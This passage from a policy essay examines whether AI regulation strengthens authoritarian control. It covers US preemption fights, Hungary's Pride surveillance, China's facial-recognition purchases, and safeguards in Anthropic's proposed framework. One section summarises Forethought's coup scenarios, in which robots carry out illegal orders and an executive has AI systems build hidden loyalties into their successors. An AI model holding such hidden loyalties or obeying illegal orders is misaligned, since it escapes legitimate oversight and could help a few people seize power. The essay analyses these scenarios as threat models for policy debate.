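Japan's promotion act of May 2025 created a national AI strategy office under the prime minister. Companies have a general duty to cooperate with government policy but face no penalty if they do not. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which scores countries on their readiness for AI risks, uses promotion acts as its example of AI legislation that imposes no legal obligations. The government can investigate harms and advise companies. After Grok produced sexualised images of real people, Japanese officials asked X in January 2026 to improve its safeguards, but they had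 no power under the act to fine it.

Japanese officials have long guided industries informally, so a ministry's advice can have considerable influence even without penalties. But a company that rejects the advice has broken no rule, which makes it harder for an official to justify punishing it.

### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and Kazakhstan's on 18 January. Vietnam has no independent courts, so an official who orders a company to suspend a chatbot after a "serious incident" will probably make the final decision on whether the incident was serious.

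During mass protests in January 2022, Kazakhstan shut down the internet across the country for several days. A government with that power hardly needs an AI law to block a chatbot, but such a law would let it act more selectively and with less damage to the economy.

It is too early to say whether either country will use its law in this way. Both also want foreign investment and a domestic AI industry, which gives officials a reason to be lenient. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* argues that China and the United Arab Emirates often put promoting AI ahead of their data and copyright laws. Lenient enforcement still leaves officials with some control, because they can choose whom to punish for violations they usually ignore.

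### The American fight over state laws

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 AI reporting order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration then sought to override the AI laws that state legislators had kept passing, using preemption, the principle that federal law prevails over conflicting state law.

In May 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to one to remove the ban. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It left the Commerce Department to identify those laws, which gave officials discretion over a vague term even though the order was meant to limit regulation.

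Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Alan Butler of EPIC, a privacy group, argued that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to cancel state laws. By the end of November, Congress had still not passed a statute canceling them.

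Lawsuits may have helped weaken Colorado's 2024 AI act. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, and the state replaced it before any court ruled and before it had taken effect. The new version, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, mostly requires notices to the people affected. EPIC said it drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado businesses had also lobbied for changes since 2024, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure on the state.

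The main proposal in Congress has become narrower. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July its sponsors took out the part on frontier models and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. In return, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but the full House had not voted on any of them by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

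In November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, now wants "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. California could then still enforce stricter rules than federal law requires. But somebody would have to decide which state laws are stricter, which could give the federal government discretion.

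Federal preemption of state AI laws would partly answer the objection that regulation helps China, because one set of national rules would cost developers less than 50 different ones. But if states could not regulate at all, companies would answer to a single federal executive, which bears on the other objection, that regulation enables authoritarian control. A developer that had fallen out with the president would have fewer state laws to obey, but nobody outside Washington could enforce safety rules against a developer the president favoured. Someone who fears authoritarian drift would therefore have reason to oppose replacing state laws with a broad federal power, even if the total number of rules fell.

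### Has the ratchet turned?

Trump revoked Biden's order, Colorado replaced its act, and the EU postponed rules that it had spent years negotiating, so the simplest version of the prediction, that regulation only grows, is already wrong. The evidence for Higgs's more careful claim is mixed.

Most of the retreats involved powers that officials had never used. Legislators changed Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk rules before either applied. At that point no agency had staff whose jobs depended on the rules, and few companies had built a business on helping others comply. Higgs would expect a retreat to become harder once such staff and businesses exist, so the delays of 2026 are weak evidence of what will happen in 2036.

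The repeal of Biden's order is better evidence against the ratchet because the reporting duty was already in force. Ending that duty returned the federal government's legal power over frontier developers almost to its 2023 level. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department founded in the same period, survived as CAISI, the government's testing centre. CAISI cannot order a company to do anything, so it hardly counts on Higgs's own measure, but its survival meant the White House had experienced testers available when it wanted to review models in 2026.

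Events since Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 fit Higgs's thesis more closely. The government withdrew its export controls on Anthropic but kept the model reviews, which looks like a surge in government control followed by a partial retreat. The reviews have become important enough that Bhutia, in *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, described them as compulsory, though the order makes them voluntary. But Higgs's claim is about what remains after a crisis ends, and the alarm about AI hacking continues.

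AI rules may also depend more on media attention than on how dangerous AI is. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that regulation grew fastest when journalists were most enthusiastic about AI. Its statistical tests could not establish whether the coverage caused the regulation.

Higgs's account also leaves out crises that lead governments to loosen rules. European governments justified the omnibus partly by citing a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned that Europe was losing its ability to compete. Companies and politicians who disliked the AI Act could use that warning just as supporters of regulation used Mythos. Emergencies seem to help people who have a proposal ready, which in AI policy includes both those who want tighter rules and those who want looser ones.

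How easily a power can be removed seems to depend a great deal on its legal form. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty with one signature, while the EU needed about eight months and the agreement of the Parliament and the member governments just to postpone part of its AI Act. This difference supports opponents of a permanent licensing statute. But if a president can abolish a power in a day, the next one can restore it just as quickly, without a vote or a public hearing.

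### AI laws and democracy ratings

Among the countries in the table, the text of a country's AI law is a poor guide to how free the country is. Freedom House rates both Japan and South Korea free, but Japan chose advice while South Korea chose binding duties. Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which it rates not free, have binding laws that resemble the EU's.

The timing offers little evidence that AI laws caused democratic decline. Vietnam and Kazakhstan were unfree long before they regulated AI. Freedom House lowered Hungary to "partly free" in 2019, five years before the AI Act. America's score fell from 94 to 83 between 2010 and 2020, when the country had almost no AI laws.

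South Korea passed its Basic Act just after its democracy came under attack. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol used the constitution's emergency powers to declare martial law and placed the media under military control. Parliament met at one the next morning and voted the decree down. It impeached Yoon on 14 December and passed the Basic Act on 26 December. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, lowered the country from a liberal to an electoral democracy for that year. The AI law came after the crisis and had nothing to do with it, though an analyst who looked only at yearly figures might link the law to the lower rating.

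Cross-national research has so far looked mostly at questions related to how AI rules change. *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García's study of 47 countries, found that people in more democratic countries accept and trust AI less. This could make democracies more likely to regulate AI, but the study measures attitudes, not laws. Filgueiras found that authoritarian countries did better at developing AI, but the study's political index leaves out long-established Western democracies, so the finding compares autocracies with other developing or formerly communist countries. It does not show that China will overtake the United States.

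Research on surveillance provides more evidence about whether the regime or the technology comes first. Yang, Yuchtman and colleagues (2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, and that they buy it from China especially after domestic unrest. Political institutions also tend to weaken around the time of these purchases. Frightened governments may be both buying the technology and weakening the institutions, so the technology may not have started the decline, though it could make the decline harder to reverse.

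PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* argues that AI's political effects depend on existing institutions and the strength of civil society. The effects of AI laws probably depend on similar conditions. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six AI systems under democratic, authoritarian and hybrid governments. One feature it examines is the "symbolic safeguard", an accountability process without real enforcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. Kazakhstan's ban on social scoring could easily become one. Even inside the EU, the AI Act did not stop Hungary from expanding police use of facial recognition in 2025.

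How officials use an AI law depends on the regime, but this is only a partial defence of such laws because the next government inherits them. Biden's reporting order and the later threat to Anthropic both relied on the Defense Production Act, which had not changed in between.

### How little the record can show so far

Freedom House's 2026 ratings cover events up to the end of 2025. By then the AI laws of South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan had not taken effect, and the European Commission could not yet fine a model developer. The published ratings therefore cannot show even large effects from these laws.

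It will take many years of data to tell whether broad AI laws contribute to democratic decline. Suppose a country has a 2 percent chance of serious democratic decline in any year, and a broad AI law, if harmful, doubles it to 4 percent. If six countries have such laws for two years, the chance of seeing no decline is about 78 percent if the laws are harmless and 61 percent if they are harmful. Two years without a decline would therefore be only about 1.3 times as likely under harmless laws, which is weak evidence that they are harmless. The six countries would need to go nearly 19 years without a decline for that record to be ten times as likely if the laws are harmless.

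The calculation also makes the generous assumptions that the countries are independent and that nothing else affects them. A decline would be just as hard to interpret, because governments that are already becoming authoritarian may be the most eager to control AI.

A better test would compare how different governments apply the same law. This could be done in the EU, whose 27 members share the AI Act but have courts and police of very different quality. If the authorities in one country used the Act mainly against the government's critics and those in another did not, the wording of the law could not explain the difference. National enforcement has hardly begun, so this comparison will have to wait until at least 2028, when the last of the postponed rules apply.

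## How AI without rules can strengthen a government's hold

A government can become more authoritarian by using AI to watch people, pick out protesters or replace soldiers who might disobey, and most countries have few laws against this. Many supporters of regulation consider this a greater danger than the misuse of AI laws. If they are right, the claim that AI regulation strengthens authoritarian control rests on an unfair comparison, because a country with no AI laws also has no special limits on how its own police and army use AI.

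This reply defends only some AI rules. Someone can support a ban on police use of facial recognition, which gives officials no power over any company, and still oppose a licensing scheme, which does not stop a government from spying with a licensed model. This is roughly Dwarkesh Patel's position.

### Data that nobody had time to read

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before a search. Patel writes, a little too broadly, that the amendment does not cover data people share with a bank, phone carrier or email provider, and that the government can buy and read such data in bulk. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to demand a person's phone location history, and federal law limits what phone and email companies may hand over. But phone apps collect much the same location data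 and sell it to data brokers, and some agencies have taken the view that the 2018 ruling does not apply to data they buy. The House voted 219 to 199 in April 2024 to pass a bill closing this gap, but the Senate did not take it up.

In practice, most people escaped scrutiny because no agency had the staff to go through everything it could obtain. If one officer can watch 20 camera feeds at once, watching 100 million cameras day and night would take about 21 million officers working 40 hours a week. At $50,000 a year each, they would cost about $1 trillion a year. AI could do the same work for a small fraction of that.

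### The price of watching every camera

Patel estimates that using AI to monitor every security camera in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. He puts the number of cameras at 100 million and assumes that a model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds. Each frame takes up 1,000 tokens, the small units in which a model processes text or images, and a fairly good open-weight model costs 10 cents per million tokens. Each camera therefore produces about 3.15 million frames a year, which cost $315 to process. The total for all the cameras is $31.5 billion, consistent with his estimate. He adds that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year.

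| Yearly fall in price | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, as Patel assumes | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3 million |
| Threefold | $31.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $390 million |
| Twofold | $31.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $7.9 billion | $2 billion |

The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence, so it could afford almost any figure in the table after the first column.

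Some of the assumptions are generous. At one frame every ten seconds, a person walking at normal speed would cover about 14 metres between frames and could cross a camera's view unseen. Recording one frame per second would cost ten times as much, but if prices fall tenfold a year, that would delay the result by only a year. The rate of decline matters much more. If prices only halved each year, the cost would take nearly seven years to drop below $300 million.

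The estimate also does not cover obtaining the footage. Shops, offices and homeowners own most security cameras in the United States, and many of these cameras store their footage on the premises. Even with cheaper AI, the government would need the owners' consent, a court order or a new law to connect them.

Acting on the results would also take labour. The cameras would produce 864 billion frames a day, so a model that raised one false alarm per million frames would raise 864,000 false alarms daily. A government could avoid this problem by storing the model's descriptions and searching them only when it became interested in somebody. This would do little to stop crimes in progress, but it would make it easy to find out whom a journalist met last month.

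Patel admires Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, but he thinks such refusals will delay it only briefly. He expects other developers to match any advance within about 12 months, and one of them to be willing to help. Open-weight models may keep the state from controlling who has AI, but they also make surveillance easier, because companies can't stop a government from running them or control how it uses them. Patel would like to believe that citizens could use AI to check their government as effectively as the government can use it to watch them, but he doubts this because the government already has a monopoly on force. He concludes that only laws and political norms can prevent AI surveillance.

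### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI strengthens an authoritarian government comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. About 28,000 of those contracts were purchases by police and other security agencies from facial recognition companies.

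When a prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, had about 18 more incidents of unrest in a quarter, its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Something else, such as economic growth, might have caused both. The economists therefore looked at unrest they could predict from the weather, since thunderstorms affect whether people gather but have no obvious bearing on police budgets. The effect of this unrest on purchases was nearly twice as large.

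The economists then tested whether the technology worked by checking whether protest-friendly weather produced fewer protests where police already had more AI. Simply comparing protests in places with more and less AI would have been misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. One standard deviation more AI, a typical difference between places, cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

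Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits the argument that the need for labour used to limit surveillance.

The finding about suppressing protest is the weaker of the two. Officials chose where to buy AI, so some other feature of those places could explain part of the result, and the estimate is only marginally significant in the simplest version of the analysis. Beraja and colleagues also do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Still, the comparison with other public bodies makes it harder to argue that places with more AI simply had better governments.

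The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, and some were for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. This lends some support to the rivalry claim, because a democracy that bans such purchases loses one way to subsidise its AI companies. But the study covers facial recognition, not frontier models, and a government can subsidise AI through contracts that don't involve repression. Beraja and colleagues mention the internet, which grew out of American military research.

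The Chinese police could use AI to strengthen the government's hold without an AI law, because they needed only a budget and no court or legislature was going to stop them from spending it.

### Rulers who no longer need people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, extends the argument about labour from surveillance to ruling. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse orders. A ruler who could give those orders to obedient machines would not have this problem. Patel's example of refusal is the Berlin Wall, which fell in 1989 when border guards would not shoot at the crowd. During South Korea's brief martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers at parliament were slow to carry out their orders, which gave legislators time to vote.

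In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival country. Nobody is planning a coup at this point. The head of state argues that the robots should obey their commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clearly deciding which comes first. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some robots carry it out.

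AI could also help people who do not command an army seize power. A company's chief executive could order the company's AI systems to build hidden loyalties into their successors, and the army might then buy those newer systems. A few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or hack into military equipment. Once in power, they could replace even their own supporters with AI. Forethought argues that such rulers might stay in power indefinitely. AI that kept pursuing the goals of a regime's founder might solve the succession problem Bryan Caplan described.

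The full scenario requires robots that can replace soldiers and AI that surpasses the best human strategists. The slower version, in which a government uses AI to censor, spread propaganda and find its opponents, requires only software, so it could begin much sooner. It would also be harder to recognise as a seizure of power.

Forethought wants rules for governments:

- Government AI should not serve partisan interests.
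- The military should buy its AI from several suppliers.
- No single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

It also recommends that governments oversee AI companies more closely, because executives could stage a coup too. Someone who holds the control claim could accept the list but object to this oversight, because it would give officials some of the powers that critics of regulation fear.

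Forethought also recommends that developers train models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. This conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's recent ruling against Anthropic, under which a supplier could lose its defence business because its models refused illegal orders.

### Europe's bans and their exceptions

The EU AI Act contains some of the best-known limits on what a state may do with AI. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, predicting that somebody will commit a crime purely from a profile of their traits, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet or security cameras. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious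 crimes. Police generally need approval from a court or an independent authority first, though in an emergency they can start immediately and apply for approval within 24 hours.

The EU AI Act leaves large gaps. It does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also allows police to identify people from recordings after an event, and a protester who is fined a week later may not care much whether they were identified live or afterwards. Police will eventually need approval for some of these searches, but the 2026 omnibus postponed that requirement along with other rules for high-risk AI.

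Enforcement is weaker against governments than against companies. A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. Enforcement of the ban on live facial recognition therefore depends heavily on the government whose police it restrains.

### Hungary and the Pride marches

Hungary tested these limits within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament allowed the authorities to ban public events that promote homosexuality or gender transition to people under 18, which in practice meant Pride marches. According to eucrim's *Hungary*, anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to €500, and the authorities could use facial recognition against people suspected of any petty offence. Parliament made these changes by amending three laws, on assembly, petty offences and facial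 recognition, according to EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025).

Brando Benifei of the European Parliament said that Hungary's plan to use facial recognition at Gay Pride would breach the AI Act (Zsiros (2025), in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*). AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the use of algorithms, pointed out that prosecuting a misdemeanour is not among the exceptions to the ban on live recognition. A European Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying that the answer depended on whether police identified people live or afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. The Act counts identification after a short delay as live, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not specify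 how long a short delay can be.

Civil liberties groups asked the Commission to open proceedings against Hungary for breaking the Act, and EFF complained that the Commission had not responded. In October, before a second march in Pécs, campaigners were still asking it to enforce the Act.

Police banned the Budapest march, and Hungary's supreme court upheld their decisions. People marched anyway on 28 June. Watermark Out News (2026) puts the crowd at more than 100,000, while PBS's *Tens of thousands march in the first Budapest Pride* gives the organisers' estimate of over 350,000. The authorities did not prosecute the participants, but they investigated Budapest's mayor (Liberties).

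The crowd's size probably protected the people in it. Facial recognition can quickly identify 100,000 people, but each fine is a separate decision that somebody can contest. At one hour per case, 100,000 fines would occupy more than 50 full-time officials for a year, while a march of 500 people would have been too small to give its members this protection.

A large crowd does not show that the threat of surveillance failed, because nobody can count the people it kept at home. Ádám Remport of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union said that the mere threat of enforcement had stifled free expression, according to INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups.

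Hungary's voters then did more than the AI Act had done by voting Viktor Orbán out in April 2026. Days later, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the 2021 law behind the Pride ban. The case concerned that law's restrictions on LGBTQ content, not facial recognition. In June, prosecutors dropped their charges against the mayor and the organiser of the Pécs march, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Freedom prevails* reports, and police authorised that year's Budapest march.

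The surveillance power outlasted the government that created it. The laws that allowed biometric monitoring were still in force in June 2026 (Kárpáti, *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok*). In October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the bans on "promotion" and "depiction" from the Child Protection Act (Ellerton, 2026, *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law*). The police's facial recognition power comes from other laws, so removing those passages does not by itself end it. The new government has had only a few months, but so far this looks like the ratchet that Robert Higgs described.

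### Amodei's proposals for the United States

Amodei wants to limit the state before AI becomes much more powerful, and his June 2026 essay makes four proposals on civil liberties.

The simplest rule would stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance and policing. Critics usually object that a ban would handicap only the police, since advertisers and foreign governments could still buy the same data. That is a better reason to restrict the brokers as well than to let police buy the data, because police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people.

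Amodei accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign armies but would ban their use inside the United States, ideally by police as well as the military. Weapons used elsewhere would have to respond to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers. A judge or a legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate authority. An off switch is easier to understand, but an enemy could try to steal it, and a court may be too slow to use it during a coup. Training avoids that delay, but the weapons would have to judge which authority is legitimate when a president and a court disagree.

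The most unusual proposal would give anyone facing regulatory or legal action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. Amodei compares this to the right to a lawyer. It could work quite well in a tax dispute, since both sides would read the same accounts and statutes. It would be harder when the government uses a model it considers too dangerous to release. Officials would then have to share the model or use a weaker one, and they would probably ask for an exception.

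Anthropic sells AI, so it would profit from a right to use AI, and it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance when the essay appeared. But the proposals would also limit what Anthropic could sell to the government. Amodei adds that neither governments nor companies can safely control such powerful AI alone.

### Would a government obey its own limits?

One objection to legal limits on a government's use of AI is that a government inclined to abuse it will ignore them. Officials interpreted "relevant" in the Patriot Act to cover nearly every American's phone records, and Hungary's parliament passed its law when the EU's ban was already in force. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power.

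The objection is most serious when a single law combines limits on the state with powers over companies. Suppose Congress passed a law that required licenses for AI models and banned AI surveillance. A later president could enforce the licensing rules strictly but interpret the ban so narrowly that it had little effect, and would then have more power than if Congress had done nothing.

A separate limit on the state does not carry this risk, because it gives officials nothing to abuse. If there were a 10 percent chance that a government would build a mass surveillance system in the next decade, a ban that worked only half the time would still cut that chance to 5 percent. Forethought adds that a leader may never think of seizing power unless a clear opportunity appears, so a safeguard can work even if a determined leader could have defeated it.

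Some limits are also easier to ignore than others. A ban on buying location data is harder to evade than a ban on "mass surveillance", because a purchase involves a contract, a payment and a broker who could reveal it. A rule that the army must buy from several suppliers would also be hard for one person to break in secret.

A weak legal limit can do harm if people rely on it. The Pentagon cited existing law as a reason for Anthropic to drop its contract terms on surveillance. A new surveillance law could give officials the same argument against the next supplier that asks for such terms, unless Congress also said that suppliers may set stricter limits.

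## Safeguards against the misuse of AI rules

Unlike a rule that only limits the state, a law against dangerous models usually has to give someone the power to block a model, and officials could abuse that power. Legislators can write safeguards into the law. The most common proposals are a closed list of risks, published criteria, independent testing, written reasons with quick court review, an expiry date, and an agency that the president cannot control. Anthropic's proposed legislation is a useful test of these safeguards because the company wants the government to be able to block models and has itself been a target of government pressure.

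### Anthropic's proposal

The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control of an AI system, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly hire an independent evaluator, who would read the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish an opinion.

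A government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer did not complete or publish the required documents.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. No American state has gone this far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills stalled, while modest ones that match industry practice became law.

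Amodei wrote in the accompanying essay that there must be "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The framework only partly specifies these. Under the three measures it describes, the agency would have to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, could act only on the listed grounds and never on its own view of the risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike, with a fast appeal for developers. But these are options that legislators can combine as they choose, so a law with none of them would still fit the framework. The framework also has no expiry date and leaves open who could dismiss the agency's head.

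### Two requests to block a model

If an official asks the agency to block a model that gives expert help with making a biological weapon, and the evaluator confirms the danger, the request should succeed, though perhaps too late. The framework ties the evaluator's published opinion to the six-monthly risk report rather than to each launch, so a model released in February might not get its first outside review until June. Amodei's essay goes further, proposing that the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

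The evaluator might also miss a danger that the agency's own scientists had found. If Congress had limited the agency to the listed grounds, the scientists could not act on their finding. They would have to argue instead that the evaluator was unqualified or rushed.

Suppose the official wants to block a model because it refuses surveillance work. Refusal is not one of the four risks. The official could call the refusal a loss of control, but the developer or the evaluator would first have to report it as a significant risk of catastrophe, and neither has any reason to.

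A cleverer official would target a company without mentioning that its model refuses surveillance work. A frontier model of this kind will probably also be good at hacking, and its evaluator may well report that as a significant risk. If evaluators report the same risk in competing models, the official can still enforce the law against only the company that refuses. The official would have genuine evidence but a political reason for choosing that company. If Congress had adopted the rule on equal treatment, the company could show a judge the published opinions on its own model and a competing one. Without that rule, the official's request to the judge could succeed.

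The official could also find fault with the evaluator's qualifications, which the framework would let the agency judge without fixed standards. The agency could use this ground even when there is no danger, and could hold up every new release until the developer hired an evaluator it liked. An agency that has to sue must persuade a judge before a ban takes effect, but if it can impose the ban itself, the developer loses sales while it appeals. The rules on equal treatment and on going to court, both of which are optional, would therefore do the most to prevent abuse.

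### Closed lists and published criteria

A closed list of risks stops officials from adding new ones, but legislators can still expand it. Before 2001, American foreign intelligence law let investigators demand records from only four kinds of business: transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) describes how the Patriot Act replaced this list with "any tangible things". The president signed the Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and the NSA later relied on the wider wording to collect phone records in bulk. A frightening AI incident could lead legislators to replace a list of four risks with similarly broad wording, and Anthropic itself expects that its list may need to change.

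A list can also become broader when it is written into law. In Anthropic's framework, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), defines a reportable incident very similarly but doesn't require death or injury. This change affects only what companies must report, but the same change to a ground for blocking releases would give officials much more discretion.

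Published criteria prevent an official from inventing a standard for one company, which the White House's unpublished framework might allow. But they only help if someone finishes writing them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

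When a regulator has set criteria, a court can test them. In 1965 the Federal Communications Commission, which awards broadcast licences, published a preference for applicants who would manage their own stations. A federal appeals court struck down the preference in 1993 because the commission had no evidence that it worked. The court could do this only because the commission had published the preference, but the ruling came 28 years after publication.

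### Independent testers

If outsiders test the models, an official cannot simply declare one dangerous. But testers often please whoever pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

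Anthropic suggests random assignment and pooled funding too, so the experiment supports this part of its plan fairly directly. But the experiment tested a remedy for pressure from companies. Under the framework, the agency might also license and rate the evaluators. An evaluator whose licence is up for renewal could feel pressure to find the risk the agency wants. Random assignment helps with this only if the agency does not decide who is in the pool.

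The Institute for Security and Technology examined another design, in which CAISI, the government's testing centre, must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses a deadline, the developer may go ahead, so an official could not extract favours by stalling. But the institute observes that the requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to keep up. A president who wanted a friend's model released untested could therefore leave posts unfilled.

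### Written reasons and quick court review

When officials have to give their reasons in writing, courts can check those reasons. In March 2018 the US Commerce Department announced that the next census would ask about citizenship, saying the answers would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. In June 2019 the Supreme Court compared this reason with the department's internal records and concluded that it was "contrived", and the census went ahead without the question.

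That took 15 months, longer than many AI models stay competitive. Anthropic's framework therefore suggests fast-tracked lawsuits for imminent dangers, or temporary measures that end after a set period unless a court upholds them. It does not specify the length of that period, which greatly affects how much an official with no real case could cost a developer. If a model earns $1 billion a month, a 90-day period could cost its developer $3 billion. A period of 14 days, the usual limit when a federal judge issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, could cost just under $500 million.

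Judges also do worse when they hear only one side. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules under which the FBI searches intercepted communications for Americans' names. In 2022, according to the Brennan Center, the court called the FBI's failures to follow those rules "persistent and widespread". That March, the government reported more than 278,000 improper searches. The people whose names the FBI searched did not know and could not object. An AI developer would know and could afford lawyers, so court review should work better, unless the evidence is classified or the judges defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case.

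### Expiry dates

An expiry date reduces the number of legislators needed to end a power, because either chamber can let it lapse by not voting to renew it. Without an expiry date, opponents have to pass a repeal and, if the president vetoes it, win two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override the veto.

American surveillance law has the longest record with expiry dates. Congress set Section 215 of the Patriot Act and two related powers to expire at the end of 2005. Liu lists six extensions, the last until June 2015. Four of them came between 2009 and 2011, before the public knew about the bulk collection of phone records. The June 2015 expiry came after Edward Snowden's leak, and Congress used it to ban bulk collection. It extended the powers twice more before they lapsed in March 2020, 14 years late. Even then, the government could keep using them for investigations that had already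 begun.

Section 702 of the same surveillance law lets agencies collect foreigners' communications through American companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 and had renewed it four times by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) counts 56 changes in the 2024 renewal. Some restricted the power, for example by banning the collection of messages that merely mention a target. Others widened it by adding drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and requiring more kinds of businesses to help with the collection.

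In April 2026 Congress extended Section 702 twice, by 10 and 45 days (The Washington Times, 2026). A three-year renewal with moderate reforms then seemed possible, but the talks collapsed (Michigan Public, 2026). Sledge (2026) explains in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democrats withdrew their support. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

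By this count, Congress extended the two sets of powers 14 times and let each lapse for more than a day only once. This record gives little reason to expect expiry dates to end powers routinely. But the 2026 lapse came when legislators had stopped trusting the people who would use the power, which is when an expiry date is most useful.

The lapse has had little practical effect so far because earlier court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) reports that two senior Republican senators had asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. In November, the leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before the new Congress met. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) describes a plan to do so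 through the annual defence bill, which legislators are reluctant to vote down.

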